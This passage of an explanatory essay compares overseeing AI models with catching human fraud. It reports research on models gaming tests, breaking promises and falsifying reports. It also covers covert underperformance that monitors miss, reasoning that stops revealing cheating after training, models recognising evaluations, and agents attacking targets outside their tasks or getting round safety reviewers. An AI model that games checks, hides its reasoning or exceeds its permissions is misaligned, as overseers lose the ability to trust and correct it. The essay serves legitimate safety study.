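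The games leave out most of what has caught capable people. No colleague sends a tip, and the overseer can't ask for bank records or return to the case in five years. The opponents were also playing a role, since the researchers had told them to deceive. The planted flaws only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to humans. A model that can plan an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out. The success rates in the games could therefore be lower or higher than those under real oversight.

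They are better evidence that the effect of a capability gap depends on the task, and overseers can sometimes choose the task. Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than its opponent does. Tax offices have a similar advantage with wages, because employers report them too.

### Reading what a model writes before it acts

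Overseers of AI can often read something close to a model's thoughts, whereas no detective can read a suspect's. Most advanced models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers can also log every action and run a case again, so inspection ought to be much easier with AI than with people. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that monitoring its agents' reasoning would probably have caught the activity behind the Hugging Face break-in if the monitoring had been running.

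Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring a model's written reasoning to work. The model must need to write out its reasoning for hard tasks, the text must be readable, and it must match what the model computed. The monitor must recognise harmful behaviour in the text, and the text must reveal something the model's actions don't. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by October 2026 and found that no company reported on all five conditions, but all three reported that monitoring was getting harder in their most advanced models. Google DeepMind also reported that the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon was still legible and informative.

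OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most detailed tests of the model, which was released in September 2026. Astra's reasoning contained incriminating information less often than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions also did significantly worse on Astra at most lengths of output, according to a passage quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

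Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest that it may manage tasks about ten times as long this way. Astra also has more control over what its reasoning contains. Forkast puts its score for this at 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. Transformer, an AI news outlet, quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI has less evidence that Astra does these things unprompted. It expects that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive acts from the actions alone. Deliberately poor work is harder to recognise because it looks much like an honest failure.

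The decline may not be an inevitable result of capability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent link between capability and monitorability in small open models. In one of them, better performance went with less revealing reasoning in mathematics but more revealing reasoning in coding. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), extra training restored much of the monitorability of models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and improved it in models without that problem. It is unclear whether this would work on a model as capable as Astra. Developers may also have commercial reasons to build models that reason without text, which Davies and Bearman note could be more efficient and more capable.

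### Teammates who copy and teammates who tell

Tips expose a great deal of human fraud, and AI agents that work in teams could also report their teammates. They have no careers to lose by doing so, but they can also learn to cheat from one another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions to report a task they couldn't complete and not to rig the result. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

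Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16. Each team shared a record of earlier submissions, labeled to show whether an automatic check had accepted them. Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Comparing the 94% with the 7% overstates the influence of teammates, because agents in teams were also told that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When Vaid told agents working alone the same thing, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. A better-controlled experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, and the first accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The effect also appeared in two other OpenAI models, where cheating rose from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

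Catching a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. They may have learned a working method from the record and also taken it as permission, as staff might if their firm sent them the details of every fraud it caught. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the automatic check had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

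Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested whether agents would report a teammate to the user. They gave similar impossible tasks to 1,260 agents from seven models, and in a third of the teams a scripted teammate announced that it had cheated. The two Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, and the other five models did so in 0% to 20%. One of those five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the teammate's message, so its silence doesn't show that it was unwilling to report. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the team's chat made little difference.

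The scripted teammate raised cheating only from 62.9% to 66.2%, a much smaller effect than in Vaid's experiments. Several models almost always cheated anyway, which left little room for an increase. Each agent also had a different task, so the teammate's message could serve as an excuse to cheat but provided no code to copy.

The Claude agents reported other agents most often and never cheated. In a team made up only of copies of Claude, they would therefore have had nobody to report. Mixing models might produce more useful tips.

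### One flaw in every copy

A company's employees differ in honesty, but it can run thousands of copies of a single AI model. In Ozer and colleagues' study, all 180 GPT-5.6 Sol agents and 178 of the 180 Gemini 3.6 Flash agents cheated, while none of the 360 Claude agents did.

Small risks of being caught therefore may not add up over many offences. Suppose 100 copies of a model each cheat once, and a monitor catches 5% of such cheats on average. If the cases are independent, the monitor has a 99% chance of catching at least one. But suppose there is instead a 5% chance that the monitor can recognise this kind of cheat and catches all 100, and a 95% chance that it catches none. The average number caught is still five, but the chance of catching any is only 5%.

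Having many copies of an AI model helps the overseer once a flaw is found in one of them. Unlike an employer who catches one embezzler and learns little about the other employees, the developer knows to look for the same flaw in every other copy, and can retrain or withdraw the model.

An AI and the AI that oversees it can also make the same errors. If two monitors each miss 10% of violations, and their errors are independent, only 1% of violations get past both. If the second monitor instead misses 60% of the violations that the first one misses, 6% get past both. Models with similar training could easily have the same blind spots. No one seems to have directly measured how often an AI and its AI overseer make the same mistake, although developers already rely on such overseers. OpenAI, for instance, used its older GPT-5.4 Thinking to check Astra's reasoning for signs that the model was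 gaming its tests.

The closest evidence is mildly reassuring. Vaid's reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats even though it was GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model that had done the cheating, so a model can recognise in others what it does itself. That was an easy case, because the cheats broke an explicit rule. An agent and its overseer are more likely to make the same errors where the agent has to judge what a user would allow. OpenAI thinks that misconduct in coding often comes from reading a user's instructions too permissively, and an overseer with the same habit might approve the same acts.

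### Training instead of punishment

Punishment may deter people who expect to be caught, but they remain as able to offend as before. Developers can retrain a model so that it stops misbehaving, which an employer cannot do with a treasurer. However, training rewards whatever the grader approves. If the grader approves what the developers intend, a model that follows their intentions behaves exactly like one that only seeks the grader's approval.

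Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and others learned the reverse.

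Next, the model did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference in promise-breaking between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. It was also much larger for the late version in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report. The last column raises a separate worry, because a developer who tested only models that believed honesty was being rewarded would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9% and might have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

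This evidence comes from a single training run of an older model, mostly on short programming tasks. Released models also go through safety training. The invented documents may have changed the models in other ways, but that would not easily explain why the late version responded so much more strongly than the early one.

Training can also make it harder for overseers to see what a model is doing. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised models whenever a monitor found cheating in their reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating, but their reasoning no longer revealed it. Punishment can make people more careful about what they write down, but the people who punish them don't usually reshape how they think.

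### Recognising a test

Random tax audits work partly because taxpayers have already filed their returns when they learn of the audit. Developers have to test a model before releasing it, so the model may behave well only because it recognises the test.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models classify transcripts as tests or real use. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the leading commercial models were also well above chance. Classifying a finished transcript differs from detecting a test while taking it, and a model that detects a test may not change its behaviour. But the ability to recognise tests seems to grow with size in open models, according to research cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment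 because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested.

More realistic tests can solve only part of the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the most serious risks arise in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real life. A model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test, however well researchers have built it.

Training against misconduct may make models better at recognising tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, used training to discourage models from secretly pursuing their own aims. The training reduced covert misbehaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation, which may explain part of the improvement.

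### From one model generation to the next

Measured misconduct has not risen or fallen steadily as models have become more capable. Højmark and colleagues recount that in June 2026 METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Three months later, in its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI described the more capable Astra as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. OpenAI shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did badly in safety tests.

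| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy system outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data in a test by Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Received a flag for serious misconduct in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
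| Showed awareness of a possible test in the same coding work | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Results for models from different companies don't follow capability either. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both advanced models, but they were at opposite extremes in Ozer and colleagues' study. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than how capable the model is.

Less revealing reasoning can't explain all of Astra's improvement, because an attack on the decoy system shows up in a model's actions, whatever it writes beforehand. The coding result is more doubtful, because OpenAI judged misconduct from the model's reasoning. As with arrests, the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misconduct and Astra misbehaved just as often,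 the monitor must have caught only 37% of Astra's. That would be a steep drop, but OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much Astra's reasoning reveals, so poorer detection could account for part of the fall in flags.

Astra may also have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weak evidence about Astra's alignment. OpenAI tried to correct for this by excluding coding tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But excluding those tasks works only if models that notice a test mention it in their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness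 of its grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when its reasoning never mentioned one.

Astra still misbehaved in some tests. AISI gave it hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, as in Anthropic's incidents. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. The targets were simulated, and Astra often suspected this. The 12% rate may overstate how often it would attack in real use if it attacked only because it thought the targets were fake, or understate it if it sometimes held back because it suspected a test. AISI is running further experiments to find out. But Anthropic's incidents showed that a model can attack real targets while believing they are fake.
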